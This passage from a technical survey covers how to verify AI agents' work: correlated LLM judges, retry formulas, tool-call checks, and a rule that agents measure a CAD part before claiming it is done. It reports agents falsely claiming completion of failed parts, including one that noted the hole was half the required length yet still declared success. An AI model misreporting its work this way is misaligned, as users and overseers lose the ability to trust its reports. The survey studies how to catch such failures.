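The share of right answers peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to about 62% with twenty, which is lower than with one check. A check raises this share only if it accepts the remaining right answers more often than the remaining wrong ones. The fifth check accepts 75.0% of the right answers that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones, so it raises the share slightly. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the right ones and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it lowers the share.

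After many checks, nearly all the remaining answers are ones that the checks almost always accept. In Han's model, checks keep helping if right answers of this kind are common enough compared with wrong ones. Otherwise, reliability levels off or eventually declines. The checks in the example accept right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones on average, but this guarantees only that the first check helps, and reliability eventually declines.

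Han tests this theory only on simulated data. The formulas assume that all the checks share one acceptance rate for a given answer and that their verdicts vary independently around it. This fits repeated runs of one verifier at a temperature above zero, or several verifiers with the same weaknesses, but not a mixture of very different checks, such as a language model and a database query. The exact percentages also depend on the beta distribution. For a real case of the reversal, Han cites Huang and colleagues' finding that self-correction can lower accuracy, but the models in that study rewrote their answers, so it doesn't test checks that only accept or reject.

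### How many independent checks a panel is worth

Some developers ask several different models to judge an answer and take the majority verdict, expecting that different models will make different mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of k judges into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

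As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If the correlation is 0.1, a thousand judges are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

Kohli (2026) measured this on real data in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96.

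The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar data sets, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a developer needs labeled examples to find out which judge is best.

The nine judges were also unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the disagreement with the human majority may reflect ambiguous sentences, but on the clearest pairs, where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

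Simple changes did not make the judges more independent. With reworded prompts, a different order of labels or a temperature of 0.5, the effective number of independent judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different developers helped little, since their average correlation was 0.389, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Kohli also tried methods that weight or model the judges' individual errors, and the ones that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

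*RoPoLL* (2026) reports similar measured values, with average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 among 13 judges on three data sets. At these correlations, a panel of any size has at most about 2.0 effective judges on the first two data sets and 1.4 on the third. The correlations appear to be between the judges' ratings, which also match when the judges are right, so the correlations may overstate how often the judges err together.

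Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how grading errors correlate when the same program checks different answers to one question. A small Qwen2.5 model answered each of 24,998 mathematics questions eight times, and simple rule-based programs graded the answers. Within a group of eight, the correlation between grading errors was 0.53, so the eight results were equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70 independent ones. The study did not measure repeated checks of a single answer, and some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between questions. The correlation also varied with the answer's format: it was 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers with text units, such as "5 cm".

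### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The effective number of judges measures how much adding judges reduces the random variation in a vote. It does not measure the chance that every judge misses the same error, which limits how many errors a series of checks can catch.

The correlations between pairs of checks don't determine how often all the checks miss the same error. Suppose that each of three checks misses half of all errors. If they are independent, 12.5% of errors get past all three. If the first two are independent and the third misses an error exactly when the other two give the same verdict, 25% get past all three. If the third instead misses an error exactly when the other two disagree, none do. In each case, any two of the checks are uncorrelated.

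*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured joint failure on real data, though the models were answering questions rather than checking answers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. No method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to a suitable model, could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on these problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.1%. Because the measured rate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

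The question format had a large effect on how often every model was wrong. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and had models write their own answers, there were 10 of 79 questions (12.7%) that every model got wrong. A large group of models choosing from options will often include one that is right by luck, so a multiple-choice test can hide a shared weakness.

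Language-model judges also tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed verdicts from eight such judges on answers that Llama 3.1 70B gave to MATH-500 problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted wrong answers at the average rate of 51%, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many.

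### Estimating the correlation

A developer can estimate the correlation in Han's formula from two verdicts on each known error:

1. Collect wrong answers from the agent, using tasks with known right answers.
2. Run the verifier twice on each wrong answer, at a temperature above zero.
3. Calculate m₁, the share of all verdicts that accept, and m₂, the share of errors that the verifier accepts both times.
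4. Put both values into the formula for ρ.

For example, suppose the verifier checks each of 1,000 errors twice and accepts 153 both times, 294 once and 553 never. Then m₁ is (2 × 153 + 294) / 2,000 = 0.3, and m₂ is 0.153. If the verdicts were independent, the verifier would have accepted about 90 errors both times. The correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3.

Han ran simulated tests with 4,000 errors and a true correlation of 0.30. Two verdicts per error gave an estimated correlation of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exactly the right value. With eight verdicts per error, Han's model predicted a reliability of 0.954 after five checks, compared with a true value of 0.953. Neither test used a real verifier.

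A similar method works for votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two answers to each labeled question are enough to set limits on the accuracy of a vote among three answers, or among a very large number of them.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate than the correlation, because it depends on errors that the verifier accepts every time or almost every time. In the example with 1,000 errors, the same counts could come from Han's beta distribution, or from a verifier that always accepts 11.4% of errors and accepts each of the others 21% of the time. Both give m₁ = 0.3 and m₂ = 0.153. Starting from p = 0.5, five checks would leave an error rate of 4.7% under the beta distribution and 10.3% with the other verifier. Ten checks would leave 1.8% under the beta distribution but still 10.2% with the other verifier.

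Collecting more verdicts per error helps distinguish errors that a verifier always accepts from those it almost always accepts, but the improvement is slow. Han simulated one verifier that always accepts 10% of errors and another that accepts the same 10% with probability 0.97. The ceiling is 0.91 for the first and 1 for the second. With five verdicts per error, the results were almost indistinguishable, because an error accepted with probability 0.97 passes all five checks 86% of the time. With 50 verdicts, the difference was clear. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since an error accepted with probability 0.97 would also pass ten checks 74% of the time.

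The wrong answers used to estimate how many errors the checks miss have to come from the agent that the checks will cover. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of the errors that stronger models make. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the same tendency on real data. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter version. Fixed tests have the same weakness. Iyengar found that the original tests of a programming benchmark accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. An estimate made with one agent can therefore be far too optimistic for a stronger successor.

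The right answers also have to come from a source other than the verifier. Rajput and colleagues ran a system in which a cheap model answers first, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. They then repeatedly retrained the cheap model on the replacements. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% according to the verifier's verdicts but ranged from 14% to 32% according to the answer key, because the retraining made the cheap model worse and the verifier accepted many of its errors.

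Even successful retraining would leave some errors, because the cheap model learns only from rejected answers and gets no correction for errors the verifier accepts. Rajput and colleagues derive a minimum error rate of roughly the initial error rate multiplied by the initial false acceptance rate. If the cheap model starts with 20% wrong answers and the verifier accepts 40% of them, the minimum is about 8%. They confirmed this mechanism in simulated data, but no real model in their experiments improved enough to test it.

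### Requiring every check or a majority

A harness can combine several verdicts by requiring all checks to accept or by following the majority. The choice affects how often right answers are accepted, as well as wrong ones. The table applies both rules to the rates in Han's example of the reversal, with p = 0.5. The last column gives the average number of attempts if the harness discards each rejected answer and tries again until one passes.

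| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Attempts per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 67% | 30% | 69.0% | 2.1 |
| Majority of five | 76% | 26% | 74.8% | 2.0 |
| All five accept | 18% | 4.9% | 78.7% | 8.7 |
| All twenty accept | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% | 119 |

Requiring all five checks to accept gives the most reliable results, but it rejects more than four fifths of the right answers. Requiring only a majority is about 4 points less reliable but accepts four times as many right answers. A right answer that one check wrongly rejects is still accepted if at least three of the other four accept it.

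However, as with votes on answers, a majority vote makes a mistake more likely if most of the checks tend to make it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated votes among checks that shared none, some or all of their errors in *VSTRESS*, and measured accuracy with right and wrong answers weighted equally. When each check was independently wrong 35% of the time, a majority vote of five raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.77. The gain shrank as the checks shared more of their errors, and it reached zero when all five always erred together.

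Hu and colleagues also ran a small comparison with real verifiers. Five checks whose errors overlapped little reached an accuracy of 0.80, and five that shared a cause of error reached 0.72 at almost the same cost. At least four of the five checks agreed on 59% of the items in the first group and 90% in the second. Those agreed verdicts were right 92% of the time in the first group but only 75% in the second, so a developer who chose the group that agreed more often would have chosen the less accurate one.

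According to Iyengar, replacing one check with a majority of k checks makes accepted answers less reliable if and only if voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. With the eight real judges on MATH-500, replacing one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. These are relative increases of 5.2% and 2.6%, so the average rates met the condition. Measured task by task, voting lowered the highest reachable reliability on 61% of the problems. Final accuracy changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points.

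On GPQA, voting led the judges to accept a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Final accuracy rose by 1.2 points when the harness chose among 4 answers per question and by 4.8 points when it chose among 64. A forecast based on average error rates, without accounting for how those rates vary with difficulty, predicted gains two to three times as large. Repetition can thus help the same judges on one kind of task but not on another.

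Extra checks also use compute that could go to extra attempts. When each verdict took as much compute as generating an answer, always using nine verdicts was 1.7 points worse than the best split between attempts and checks on MATH-500 and 3.8 points worse on GPQA. Always using one verdict was 0.1 points worse on MATH-500 and 2.6 points worse on GPQA.

### Retrying until an answer passes

If a harness makes only one attempt, every false rejection loses a correct answer. Iyengar measured this loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A language model scored each proposed fix, and the harness rejected those below 0.5. With one attempt per problem, this filter lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

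Retrying can recover some of the loss. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give exact formulas for a harness that keeps trying until an answer passes. Let A be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and B the chance that it is wrong and passes. If the attempts are independent and have the same chances, then:

error rate of accepted answers = B / (A + B)

average number of attempts = 1 / (A + B)

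A and B describe the verdict of the whole set of checks, so the checks may be correlated with each other. In Aksu's example with five independent checks, A is 0.180 and B is 0.00014, so the harness needs an average of 5.5 attempts per accepted answer, or about 28 checks if it runs all five on each attempt. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on arithmetic chains, a yes-or-no check cost 0.87 times as much as an attempt. At that price, an accepted answer in Aksu's example would cost as much as about 30 attempts if the harness used five checks, and 3.5 if it used one.

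Han suggests that when a harness retries, false rejections only add attempts and don't lower reliability. Zhao and colleagues' formulas contradict this, because false rejections make A smaller, which raises the error rate. In Han's example with twenty checks, the harness would make 119 attempts on average, and 38% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

Allowing more attempts on one question doesn't change the error rate of accepted answers either. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that a higher limit only makes the harness less likely to run out of attempts. Lowering the error rate requires a better way of producing answers or checking them.

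If the agent can't solve some of the questions, more attempts can raise the overall error rate, because each retry on those questions gives another wrong answer a chance to pass the check. A check that accepts 5% of wrong answers would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they counted the harm from accepted errors.

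The formulas also assume that each new attempt has an independent chance of passing, but false rejections tend to recur on the same task. In Xin's data, a grader that misjudged one answer was likely to misjudge others to the same question. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that language models write to verify agents' work, found a more extreme pattern. In one batch of 222 such programs, about a third rejected every result for their task, right or wrong. Across the models tested, these always-rejecting programs caused 88% to 96% of all false rejections. On those tasks, a harness that retries until an answer passes would use up all its attempts and deliver nothing, even if the agent's first answer had been right.

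## Checks that gather new evidence, and rules for when they run

An agent that rereads its answer works from the same text that produced the answer. If a calendar tool returned "created" for a Monday meeting without creating it, nothing in that text reveals the error, so the agent will miss it however many times it rereads. Listing Monday's events again can catch this kind of error, because the result depends on whether the meeting exists.

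Checks that gather new evidence can also miss errors, depending on when they run and what they examine. They help only if the agent runs them and acts on the result.

### Checking a call before it runs

A check before a tool call can stop a harmful action, but it can use only the request, the conversation and the tool's description. The kind that takes the least computation is a set of fixed rules. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) uses three: the tool must exist, the call must include every required argument and no unknown ones, and each value must have the right type, such as text or a whole number. These rules miss values that are wrong but have the right type, such as Manchester in place of London.

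Gurram measured this gap with a rule that stopped a run after two tool errors. It stopped 3.2% of 374 runs that had a valid but wrong argument planted in the first call, and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without a planted argument.

A check can catch the wrong city only if it compares the call with the request. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source collection of checks from IBM, including one called SPARC. SPARC first applies fixed rules, and then one or more language models check whether the tool suits the request, whether the conversation supports each value and whether the agent has skipped a necessary step. SPARC also converts dates and units to the format the tool expects. If it rejects a call, it gives the agent the reason and a suggested correction, and the agent tries again.

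When GPT-4o reviewed its own calls this way on τ-bench's airline tasks, pass^1 rose from 0.470 to 0.485 and pass^4 from 0.260 to 0.300. Gains this small could be due to chance, given how much scores vary between runs of an unchanged agent.

A model that judges arguments also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for improving tool calls, the model is instructed to accept an argument when unsure about it. This reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. The same instructions give 0 to 12 as a reasonable range for a clock hour, so a model that followed them literally would reject a meeting at hour 14.

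Some agents write a short program that makes several tool calls, and a mistake can pass from one tool to the next without causing an error message. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it runs. A language model uses the task and the tools' documentation to write a checklist for that task. The checklist covers the choice of tools, their arguments, the source of each value and the form of the output. The model marks each item as passed or failed, and the agent revises the program for up to five rounds. In one example, the program put "-pool" in a hotel-preference argument, which would have run without an error. The model flagged the argument and proposed filtering the results after the call.

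The table gives average success rates for seven models on M3ToolEval, a benchmark of tasks that combine several tools:

| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 62 |
| Free-form review of the program | 64 |
| Running the program and revising it | 74 |
| Fixed checklist before running | 78 |
| Task-specific checklist before running | 86 |

Running the program produces new evidence, but it helped less than either checklist. LeVine and colleagues explain that this method revises a program only after an error message, and most of the mistakes didn't produce one. A check that gathers new evidence can catch an error only if the error affects that evidence.

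The checklist depends on accurate documentation. When the documented argument names were wrong, the method did worse than the alternative instead of better. It also brought no gain on API-Bank, where most tasks need only one call.

The model's internal activity while it writes a tool call is another possible source of evidence. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small classifier on this activity, using calls that either matched a stored correct call or differed from it. For GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier flagged 53% of the wrong calls, and 86% of its flags were right. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it flagged 62% of the wrong calls, but only 34% of its flags were right.

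Making the same request three times and comparing the calls worked better for GPT-OSS-20B, catching 79% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms. The classifier takes much less compute because it uses values the model computes anyway. But a developer has to train one for each model and needs access to the model's internals.

### Checking the result of a call

A check before a call cannot show what the tool will do, but reading the output afterwards catches some failures. ALTK's Silent Error Review compares the output with the user's request and can detect, for example, a response marked as successful that contains the text "Service under maintenance". Wright and colleagues found that this review nearly doubled one of their two measures of success on database queries. However, false output would still pass if it were well formed.

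Checking a postcondition avoids this problem by querying the outside system. It matters most when the agent does not know whether an action happened. Suppose an agent has to pay a $500 invoice:

1. The agent calls the payment tool. The payment goes through, but the reply gets lost and the harness reports a timeout.
2. If the harness simply retries, the supplier receives another $500.
3. If the harness first looks up payments for that invoice, it finds the $500 and reports success without paying again.

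In a method called verify-before-retry, the harness looks up whether a payment exists before trying it again. If the lookup shows that no payment exists, the harness retries, and if the result is inconclusive, it waits and looks again.

The lookup can be wrong because some systems briefly show old data after a change. The harness might then find no payment and pay twice. Some systems protect against this by supporting idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label that stays the same for every attempt at one payment, so the system can carry out that payment at most once.

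*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested the method in a simulated system with two tasks. In one, the agent had to create and activate a customer record and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice and create a matching record. A Gemini Flash-Lite model attempted each task 25 times with each method at three fault levels, for 300 runs in total.

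At the highest level, there was a 35% chance of a timeout after the action had started and a 25% chance that a change was not immediately visible. Some actions also took effect only partly or conflicted with other changes. Both methods faced the same sequence of planted faults and could retry each call once. The table gives percentages of runs, first with plain retries and then with verify-before-retry.

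| Task and fault level | Successful runs | Runs with duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92 → 100 | 20 → 0 |
| Customer, medium | 84 → 100 | 44 → 16 |
| Customer, high | 64 → 100 | 72 → 20 |
| Invoice, low | 100 → 100 | 32 → 0 |
| Invoice, medium | 96 → 96 | 52 → 16 |
| Invoice, high | 96 → 100 | 76 → 20 |

Duplicates fell at every level. The reduction was statistically significant in all three invoice rows (p = 0.0002 to 0.016) and for customers at the high level (p = 0.0005), but narrowly missed significance in the other two rows (p = 0.050 and 0.062). The success rate rose significantly only for customers at the high level (p = 0.0016). Measuring only success rates would have missed much of the problem, since plain retries completed 96% of the invoice tasks at the high level but duplicated an action in 76% of them.

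The comparison flatters the method somewhat, because the instructions for the plain agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A separate set of runs on the customer task at the medium level compared three versions:

| Version | Successful runs | Runs with duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without looking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Look, but never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
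| Look, then retry if the action is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

The improvement came from checking, and retrying afterwards added no measurable benefit. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a retry can repair a real failure but can also duplicate an action or introduce a new fault.

The developer has to write a postcondition for each kind of action, and an incomplete one misses errors. A check that only tests whether an invoice row exists would accept a row with no amount. Even a complete postcondition shows only that the action took place. If the agent paid $500 when the user owed $50, a query confirming the $500 payment would still pass.

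### Measuring before claiming completion

Some tasks end in a product that software can measure. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) studied agents that write computer-aided design (CAD) code, which builds three-dimensional models of mechanical parts. The 13 tasks included a washer, a stepped shaft and a plate with four holes. A grading program measured each part and applied 122 checks in total, of properties such as dimensions, hole positions and volume.

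Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted every task three times, for 156 attempts per condition. An attempt counted as a silent failure if the agent claimed to be done and the code produced a valid solid, but the part failed at least one check.

The main conditions were:

- **One attempt.** The agent wrote the code once and saw no measurements.
- **Measure before claiming.** The harness ran the code and returned the part's measurements, such as its overall size and the radius and length of each hole. It did not reveal the grader's targets or verdict. If the agent claimed completion while submitting new code, the harness rejected the claim until the agent had seen measurements of that code.
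- **Separate checker.** One model played a planner, a coder and a checker. The checker saw the same measurements and decided whether to accept the part.

A further condition, an ablation, removed the rule but gave the agent the same measurements. The agent could then finish by submitting new code and claiming completion at the same time.

| Condition | Parts right (%) | Completion claims that were right (%) | Silent failures |
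|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 64.1 | 64.1 | 22 (14.1%) |
| Measurements without the rule | 64.1 | 67.6 | 14 (9.0%) |
| Measurements with the rule | 77.6 | 96.0 | 5 (3.2%) |
| Separate checker | 61.5 | 95.5 | 4 (2.6%) |

When the ablation removed the rule that agents must look at their measurements before finishing, agents that could get measurements produced no more correct parts than agents that had only one attempt. With the rule in place, access to measurements increased the number of correct parts.

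The drop from 14 silent failures without the rule to 5 with it is uncertain (p = 0.056). Silent failures fell from 6 to 1 for Haiku, from 4 to 0 for Sonnet and from 4 to 2 for DeepSeek, but rose from 0 to 2 for Qwen. The researchers also tested Sonnet and Qwen without the rule three months after testing them with it, and they reached Sonnet through a different service. The evidence that the rule made completion claims more accurate is much stronger, since the rise from 67.6% to 96.0% is far too large to be due to chance.

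An agent can still disregard the results of a check. DeepSeek designed a bushing (a lined sleeve) with a hole 15 mm deep instead of 30 mm. The measurements showed the error, and the agent's final message mentioned that the hole was half the required length, but it still claimed the task was complete.

Completion claims were about as reliable with the separate checker as with the rule, but the checker accepted only 57.1% of attempts, compared with 80.8% under the rule. It rejected 11 correct parts. The coder also failed to produce a valid solid in 53 attempts, perhaps because it received the checker's comments instead of the measurements.

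Rodrigues and colleagues then audited their own grader. When they added stricter checks, such as one that tested whether a hole went all the way through, 18 of 519 stored attempts changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. The original grader had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection.

A mechanical engineer also judged 81 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with them on 82.7% of the parts. Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned one L-shaped bracket with an ambiguous specification. With that task excluded, silent failures still fell from 16 of 144 with one attempt to 2 of 144 with the rule, so the ambiguity does not explain the improvement. The engineer co-wrote the paper, and an outside expert might have disagreed with the grader more often.

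The choice of tolerances did not explain the reduction either. The rule reduced silent failures from 33 to 17 when the researchers made every tolerance four times stricter, and from 15 to 5 when they made every tolerance four times looser. But thirteen common parts are too few to predict error rates on other work. The grader also did not test whether a part could be manufactured, so a part that passed every measurement might still be impossible to make.

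### Mandatory and optional checks

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) studied agents that decide for themselves whether to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on 31 mathematics problems with calculation tools. In half of the 496 trials, the researchers set the harness to replace one tool result with a plausible wrong one. In some of these trials the agent never called the targeted tool, and one trial could not be graded, which left 220 graded trials with a wrong tool result.

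The researchers compared four policies:

- The agent had no dedicated check.
- The harness always asked the agent to review its reasoning, tool use and answer before finishing, and the agent could recalculate.
- The agent could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result.
- The agent could check a result by a different mathematical method, such as substituting a root back into an equation.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers after a wrong tool result. The last column shows the share of trials in which the agent checked the result in any way, including by recalculating it on its own.

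| Policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | Trials with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dedicated check | 72.4 | 81.5 | not reported |
| Mandatory review | 100 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3 | 80.0 | 68.5 |
| Optional different method | 79.3 | 84.6 | 74.5 |

Mandatory review restored accuracy to 100%, while the optional checks left it at about 80%. The agents called the optional fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials and the optional alternative method in only 19 of 55. Under these two optional policies, the agents were right in 76 of 78 trials when they checked in any way, and in 12 of 31 when they did not.

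One check always ran, while the others ran only when the agent chose them, so these figures do not show that reviewing one's own work is a better check than asking a fresh reviewer. Agents may also have chosen the optional checks mainly when an error was easy to notice, which would make those checks look more accurate than they are. A fair comparison would require every check to run each time.

The sample was small, with 25 to 29 trials for each model and policy. The gain from mandatory review was statistically significant for Haiku (p = 0.0078) but not for Sonnet (p = 0.0625).

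The conditions also made recovery easy. The problems were simple enough to solve without tools. Only one result per trial was wrong, so an agent that repeated the call got the true value, as happened in 11 of the 55 trials with mandatory review. A permanently faulty tool would return the same wrong value. The review did little harm. When tool results were correct, each model wrongly distrusted a result in 1 of 31 trials and still answered every graded problem correctly.

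In earlier experiments, simply asking a model to reconsider could lower its accuracy. Here the agent could collect new evidence during the review, and in 39 of the 55 trials it made a different tool call after the wrong result. Yang and colleagues' instruction to verify conflicting tool results, which left the decision to the agent, had much less consistent effects.

### Directing checks at disagreements

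A long report may contain hundreds of claims, and checking all of them is expensive. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, use several attempts at the same task to decide where to look. The model that wrote the attempts also checks them, but it has access to the source files and can run calculations. The process has three stages, each in a separate conversation:

1. A resolver finds claims on which the attempts differ and looks for evidence that settles them.
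2. A challenger takes claims that all the attempts share and looks for evidence against them. It also looks for requirements that every attempt missed.
3. A final stage reviews both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

In the paper's worked example, two reports give a company's revenue as 100 million US dollars and a third gives 120 million. The resolver finds that the first two used a draft, so 120 million is right. The challenger finds that the currency should be euros. Comparing the reports could not reveal this error because all three used dollars.

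Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks of office work, spreadsheets and code. The table gives average scores:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Ordinary checking with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
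| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |

VeriHarness scored 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini and 6.4 points higher with Claude. Access to the files explains only part of this gain, since ordinary checking with the same access added about 2 points. VeriHarness also used a library of written advice on common errors, and Claude's score fell from 56.1 to 53.8 without that library.

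The gains came mostly from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. On a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work, choosing among Claude's ten attempts scored 6.1 points above their average on the 262 tasks where the answers differed, but only 0.6 points above on the 154 tasks where all ten gave the same answer.

On that benchmark, 34% of the claims that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. In about 70% of the shared errors the challenger missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result while the mistake was in a later step. It never rejected a correct unanimous claim.

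### A monitor that mostly refused to answer

Gurram tested a safeguard that makes no new calls and takes about 7 microseconds per run. It blocks the agent's answer after two tool errors, or if the final answer contains a number that no tool returned.

On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of all tasks, as scored by the original text-matching grader. But the monitor refused 33.5% of the tasks, and refusing the same number at random would have lowered the figure to 37.1%, so only about 4 points of the 23-point drop came from choosing which tasks to refuse.

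Even this small advantage disappeared under Gurram's stricter validator, which could grade 475 of the tasks. The monitor refused 186 of them, and the unmonitored agent had been wrong on 100 of those. Refusing the same number at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall comes from variation between the two sets of runs, but the result is no evidence that the monitor can recognize wrong answers. Its refusals were also no more accurate than random ones on three open models.

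One cause was the rule about numbers, which also matched list numbering and parts of dates. The rule about tool errors fired mostly when the harness was poor. When the harness showed the model argument names and types, malformed calls nearly disappeared.

### Comparing checks at equal coverage and cost

A check that refuses answers is useful only if it delivers fewer wrong answers than random refusal would at the same coverage. If a share e of the original answers is wrong and the harness delivers a random share c of them, delivered wrong answers make up e × c of all tasks. This gives the 37.1% for GPT-4o-mini (55.8% × 66.5%).

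The same idea allows a comparison of two checks:

1. Apply both checks to the same saved answers, and record each check's coverage and the error rate among the answers it accepts.
2. If a check produces a score, adjust the threshold until the coverages match. If it only accepts or rejects, discard some of the more permissive check's accepted answers at random.
3. Compare the remaining error rates, using enough tasks to rule out chance.

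If the checks also change the answers, as in the CAD study, whole systems have to be compared. Agents that measured before claiming completion delivered parts in 80.8% of attempts, and 4.0% of those parts were wrong. With the separate checker, the figures were 57.1% and 4.5%. Randomly discarding 29% of the parts from the agents that measured would match the checker's coverage and still leave about 4.0% wrong. The checker therefore offered no gain in accuracy to make up for the parts it withheld.

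A reported gain can also shrink when compared with a simple baseline. Agents with one attempt claimed completion 153 times, and in 33 of those cases the code did not produce a valid solid. A harness could catch these failures by running the code, without another call to the model. Rejecting them would leave coverage at 76.9%, with 18.3% of the delivered parts wrong. The measuring rule delivered slightly more parts with a far lower error rate, so its benefit went well beyond catching broken code.

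It also used more tokens. The table shows the total number of tokens the models read and wrote per correct part delivered. The figures for agents with one attempt are calculated after applying the test for broken code, which uses no tokens.

| Condition | Delivered parts per 100 attempts | Wrong parts among those delivered | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per right part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then run the code | 77 | 18.3% | 946 | about 1,500 |
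| Measure before claiming | 81 | 4.0% | 4,370 | about 5,600 |
| Separate checker | 57 | 4.5% | 5,066 | about 9,300 |

To compare methods at equal cost, the developer should spend what the cheaper method saves on improving its results, such as through more attempts or another check. Zhang and colleagues started every method from the same ten attempts, so differences in cost came from the checking. With Gemini, using VeriHarness to choose an attempt cost $1.44 per task. A rival method cost about ten times as much and gained roughly half as many points. A user who currently makes only one attempt would also have to pay for the other nine.

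The best check to use can differ depending on whether the goal is to save time, tokens or money. In LeVine and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1, the task-specific checklist took 30 seconds per task and reached 85% success. Running the program and revising it took 3.1 seconds and reached 75%. Using a checklist to choose among five programs took the longest, about 78 seconds, and reached 76%.

Repeated runs can also have side effects that none of these units measure. If the program sends a payment, running it to look for errors may send the payment again, whereas a check made before the program runs does not affect the account.
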